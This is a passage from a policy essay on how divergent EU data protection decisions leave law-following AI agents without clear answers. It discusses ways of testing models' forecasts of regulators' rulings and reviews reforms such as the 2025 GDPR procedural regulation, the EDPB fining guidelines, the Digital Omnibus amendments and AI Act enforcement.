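|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for Ireland, 70% for the EDPB | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.065 |
| 50% for both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Allowed" (0% for both) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Forbidden" (100% for both) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Either single label scores worse than a forecast of complete uncertainty, and the model that forecast different decisions from the two bodies scores best. Over many cases, testers would also check calibration, meaning that a breach should be found in about three in ten of the cases forecast at 30 per cent. This tests how well a model predicts officials' decisions, as Holmes's reading of conflicting verdicts requires.

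A model trained after 2022 has probably read how Meta's case ended, which could invalidate the test, so old case files are suitable only for testing older models. Pending cases avoid this problem. Researchers could record models' forecasts now for the General Court's ruling on WhatsApp, the new Luxembourg decision on Amazon and the Belgian decision on VRT's cookie banners, though they might wait years to score them.

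Another difficulty is that drafts and objections are mostly confidential. Published decisions summarise them, but the body writing the summary already knows its conclusion, so its account of the facts may reveal the answer. This could be one reason why the models that Sadhu and colleagues tested so rarely needed the rule. To solve this, the authorities would have to release the original documents, at least to researchers.

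The EDPB told the lead authority to change its draft in all of its first nine disputes, so a model could score well by always predicting that the draft will be changed. The test set would therefore also need drafts that drew no objection and individual objections that the EDPB rejected. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) found that the year and the country helped to explain the size of fines. If a language model cannot beat a simple forecast based on those two facts, its results are not evidence that it understands the case.

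A smaller version needs no secret files, because Marino and colleagues have published each expert's scores. Anyone could ask a model to predict the spread of those scores instead of the median. The format of *EADC* (2026), a test of 24 models including GPT 5.5, could also be adapted. It has 4,435 compliance questions, and each answer is scored on points it must include or avoid. A correct answer about the old Facebook posts would have to give both the Cologne court's view and the Hamburg authority's, without saying that the question is settled.

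## Would different institutions give agents a clearer answer?

Some legal questions would remain open even if a model could correctly predict every authority's decisions. Only legislators, authorities and courts can settle them, and the EU is changing how they do so. A reform helps a law-following agent if it produces an answer sooner, makes the answer binding on every authority, or makes it available before the agent acts.

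### Deadlines for cross-border cases

A lead authority currently has no fixed deadline for its investigation, but Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 will set one. The Official Journal published the regulation on 12 December 2025, according to EUR-Lex's legislative record, *Procedure 2023/0202/COD COM (2023) 348*. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 2 April 2027, as Pingen reports in the legal journal eucrim. MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law* (2025) gives the same application date, based on the published text. The investigation deadlines cover only complaints made and inquiries opened after that date, so they will not speed up the VRT or TikTok cases.

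The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) gives the lead authority:

- six weeks from receiving a complaint to confirm that it is the lead authority, or to refer a dispute about this to the EDPB
- three months from the confirmation to send the other authorities a summary of the key issues, on which they have four weeks to comment
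- 15 months from the confirmation to circulate a draft decision, with one extension of up to 12 months for exceptionally complex cases
- three months from the end of the objection period to revise the draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB

The limit is 12 months instead of 15 for simple cases, in which the lead authority sees no reasonable doubt about the scope. *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, gives 12 months as the limit for regular procedures, which does not match the final text.

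If a case goes to a vote and everyone uses all the time allowed, the final decision comes about two years after the lead authority confirmed its role, or three years with the extension. The WhatsApp decision took 33 months. Its draft took just over 24 months and would have met the extended deadline of 27 months. An agent that took a disputed action ten times a day would still take it about 7,300 times in two years. The new rules set no deadline for courts.

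Many complaints are already decided faster than this. noyb's *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation*, from April 2025, put the average time to a decision at about eight months, and at four and a half months in countries that already had a deadline. The new limits will therefore matter most in slow cases, which include those where authorities disagree.

An authority that misses a deadline faces few consequences, because its late decision remains valid. If a complainant sues the authority for failing to handle the complaint, the court must consider the delay. If the lead authority misses even an extended deadline, another authority that had warned that action was needed can take provisional measures in its own country without proving urgency. These measures protect people there, but they could also leave an agent with different answers in different countries for up to three months.

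### Agreeing early on what to investigate

Under the new rules, authorities will argue about the scope of an investigation near its start, when the lead authority sends its summary. In the dispute over Meta's use of sensitive data, they argued about scope after the draft decision. If they can't agree on the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. This makes an agent less likely to wait years for a ruling that leaves out the question it needed answered.

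The EDPB's early decision covers only the scope of the investigation. According to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*, the Parliament had wanted authorities to be able to refer to the EDPB any disagreement about the summary's contents. An early ruling on the disputed law would help an agent more, though the company would have had little chance to defend itself by then.

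In return for this early say, an authority generally loses the right to object later to a scope it accepted or did not comment on. It can still object if the lead authority fails to investigate an agreed point, or if new information reveals a significant risk. A small authority may have only four weeks to notice a missing question, before anyone has gathered much evidence. Some authorities that appear to agree on the scope may therefore simply not have commented.

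Every complaint must also end in a decision that someone can challenge in court, but the authority need not decide whether the company broke the law. If a company has stopped an alleged breach of a person's right to see or erase their data, and the complainant doesn't object within four weeks, the authority can close the complaint as having lost its purpose. This gives the complainant a quick result but leaves the agent without a ruling on whether the company's earlier conduct was lawful.

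Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated the regulation for the Parliament, says in Greens/EFA's *GDPR* that it ends "years of legal limbo". The consumer group BEUC saw some progress, according to Euronews (2025), but Schrems predicted less enforcement and thought the courts might annul the regulation. EDRi welcomed the deadlines but objected that lead authorities keep too much discretion and can withhold documents from complainants. noyb had warned that the draft contained roughly ten types of procedure and would generate more disputes. noyb's criticism matters most for an agent, because a court that annuls a decision on procedural grounds may leave open whether the conduct was lawful.

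### More consistent fines

In September 2026 the EDPB adopted guidelines on when to impose a fine, which were open to comments until 13 November. They set out five steps:

1. Check that the GDPR or national law allows a fine for this breach.
2. Determine whether the company under investigation is liable for it.
3. Decide whether the breach was intentional or negligent.
4. Weigh aggravating and mitigating factors. A minor breach will generally lead to no fine, and for any other there is a strong presumption in favour of one.
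5. Consider whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and whether the case calls for an exception.

The guidelines could prevent fines from being annulled as Amazon's was, because they tell authorities to consider negligence and proportionality. They may also reduce objections about fines. But they apply only after an authority has found a breach. If the Belgian authority considers the bicycle shop's letter unlawful and the French authority does not, the guidelines tell the Belgian authority whether to fine the shop, but not which authority is right about the letter.

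### Changing the rule

Legislators can end a dispute between authorities by changing the disputed rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other laws that is supposed to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Act amendments have been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still proposals. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027, and the two must then negotiate a common text with the Commission (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members of the Parliament.

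For AI training, the most important proposal is Article 88bis, which the Commission's version numbered 88c. It would amend the GDPR to say that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop and operate AI. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the idea, provided that legislators added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that governments had explicitly rejected the proposal, but they put it back six months later.

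The main argument for the amendment is certainty. KIberblick notes that AI developers already often rely on legitimate interests, although the legal position has been contested. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government chaired the talks, said the changes would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

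It is less certain how much the amendment would settle. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary on the Commission's version, finds limited practical value in it because companies can already rely on legitimate interests and the outcome would still depend on assessing each case. noyb reads the Council's version much more broadly. Its *AI* (2026) argues that a company's interest in AI would automatically outweigh people's rights, even for people who were never its customers and for data they entered decades ago. noyb adds that the text's safeguards, such as the right to object, merely repeat existing duties. It also complains that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights, and expects large American companies to benefit most because they hold the most data.

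These two readings would give an agent different answers. If companies still have to weigh the interests in each case, the Hamburg authority and the Cologne court could keep disagreeing about old Facebook posts. If noyb is right, the amendment would settle the question in Meta's favour for future training. The agent would then have a clear answer, but noyb objects that it would be the wrong one. noyb is campaigning against the amendment, which gives it a reason to read the text broadly. Still, legislators who want to end the dispute would have to say whether companies must continue to apply the balancing test.

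The Commission also proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would count as personal only for an organisation that can reasonably identify the person. Charging records without names could then be personal data for the bicycle chain, which can match them to its customers, but not for a research firm that receives a copy. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected this and kept the present definition. They added wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes.

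A working paper from the Council of the EU would require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when such codes effectively prevent others from identifying someone. That could give developers criteria before anyone shares the data or complains about it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised an earlier draft for moving reforms from the binding text into recitals and EDPB guidance. The criticism is fair, because guidance binds companies less firmly than an article of law. For an agent, though, guidance from a single body would be better than thirty separate interpretations.

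Legislation is also slow. The Parliament will need at least 15 months from the Commission's proposal to reach its opening position, whereas the EDPB produced Opinion 28/2024 in 13 weeks. Once an amendment applied, it would bind every authority, and an agent could read it before acting. The Court of Justice could still annul the amendment if it violated the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Advice before launch

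Ireland's Data Protection Commission already advises some companies before they launch AI products. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how supervision staff dealt with such products between 2021 and 2025, and calls the arrangement a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". Companies discuss a product with the staff, who try to identify serious risks while the design can still be changed. Participation is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The staff handled many more AI products as generative AI spread.

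The timing of such advice suits an agent, but the GDPR does not make it binding on other authorities, and they receive no draft to object to. For example, Meta's talks with the Irish authority about AI training did not stop the Hamburg authority from taking the first step towards a ban.

Advice may help a company argue that it was not negligent, although a similar argument failed in *Schenker*. The AI Act gives more protection to companies that test products in the official sandboxes it creates. In the version that legislators adopted in 2024, a company that follows the sandbox's terms and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act. If a data protection authority took part and gave guidance, the company is also protected from data protection fines, though neither protection makes its conduct lawful.

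The Irish authority could make its advice more reliable in other countries by sending it to the other authorities and giving them a few weeks to object. Those authorities would need staff to read it, and companies might become less open about unreleased products. A bicycle shop in Lyon still couldn't use confidential advice to Meta, although it can use the general recommendations in the Irish report.

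### Central enforcement

The AI Act divides enforcement differently from the GDPR. The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, so national authorities have no occasion to issue conflicting decisions about them. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) points out that some countries have given this job to their data protection authority and others have not.

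The 2024 text of the Act has no lead authority for these systems. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules and the company does not fix it, the authority restricts the system at home and notifies the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must follow it. If another authority objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether every country must restrict the system or the first one must lift its restriction. For practices that the Act bans, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

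This procedure is faster than the GDPR's and also ends in one answer for everyone. But it begins only after an authority has investigated and acted, so the answer still comes after the conduct. If an authority clears a system or never looks at it, the others have no restriction to object to, although they can open their own cases. The Act also leaves the GDPR's requirements in place, so a model could satisfy the Commission while data protection authorities still disagreed about the legal basis for its training.

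Zenner and Koomen doubt that giving the Commission more power is enough, because they argue that trade politics influence it. They say the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under another digital law in 2025 after American tariff threats. They propose turning an existing EU agency, which manages health and digital programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff. It would take over a cross-border GDPR case only if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had broken down. If the agency missed a deadline and did not resolve the problem, an appeal board could set a binding completion date. That is stricter than the new GDPR procedure, under which a late decision remains valid.

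Ordinary disagreements would remain under the proposal because national authorities would keep domestic cases. Shops in Lyon and Ghent could still get different answers about the same letter. A more powerful agency would face a legal obstacle, because the Court of Justice has held since 1958 that EU agencies may not have wide discretion that amounts to making policy. In 2014 the Court accepted discretionary powers with precise limits. It is uncertain whether the balancing test for legitimate interests is precise enough.

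| Reform | Sooner? | Binding on every authority? | Before the agent acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR procedural regulation | Yes, in slow cases | As now, in cross-border cases | No |
| Fining guidelines | No | No, and only about fines | Not on whether conduct is lawful |
| Article 88bis | Not before 2027 | Yes, as far as its wording is clear | Yes, for later training |
| Irish supervision | Yes | No | Yes |
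| AI Act dispute procedure | Yes, once an authority has acted | Yes, for AI Act questions | No |
| Digital Enforcement Agency | Probably, in cases it takes over | Yes, in those cases | No |

### Reasons to keep many authorities

A single authority would end disagreement between authorities, but it could still be wrong. If the Irish authority had been the only one in Europe in 2021, its view of Meta's contract would have applied everywhere until a court rejected it. But other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the Irish authority. Strict authorities make mistakes too, and a central authority that shared the Dutch view of commercial interests would have imposed that view on all of Europe. A thousand shops using copies of one agent face a similar risk, because they could all repeat the same mistake.

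Having many authorities also helps keep enforcement independent. A company or government that influences one authority still has to deal with objections from the others, which makes such pressure easier to counter but does not eliminate it. Zenner and Koomen note that the GDPR requires national authorities to be independent, while the Commission faces no equivalent requirement when it enforces digital laws. They also criticise national enforcement because governments may protect local industries, and they cite Ireland's appointment of a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner.

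Having many authorities also makes it more likely that one of them will act. Italy's early ban on ChatGPT led OpenAI to change its service within weeks, whereas a central agency with other priorities might have waited.

Authorities can keep their separate powers to investigate and still agree in advance on what the law means. The EDPB's fining guidelines include 14 practical examples of how to choose a sanction. The EDPB could publish a similar set for legitimate interests, with a verdict on each example. Opinion 28/2024 mostly listed factors to consider. The examples could include the bicycle shop's letter and the old Facebook posts. The authorities would have to agree on the verdicts or vote on them, and the Court of Justice could later overrule them. But a developer could train an agent on the examples as soon as the EDPB published them, without waiting for a complaint.
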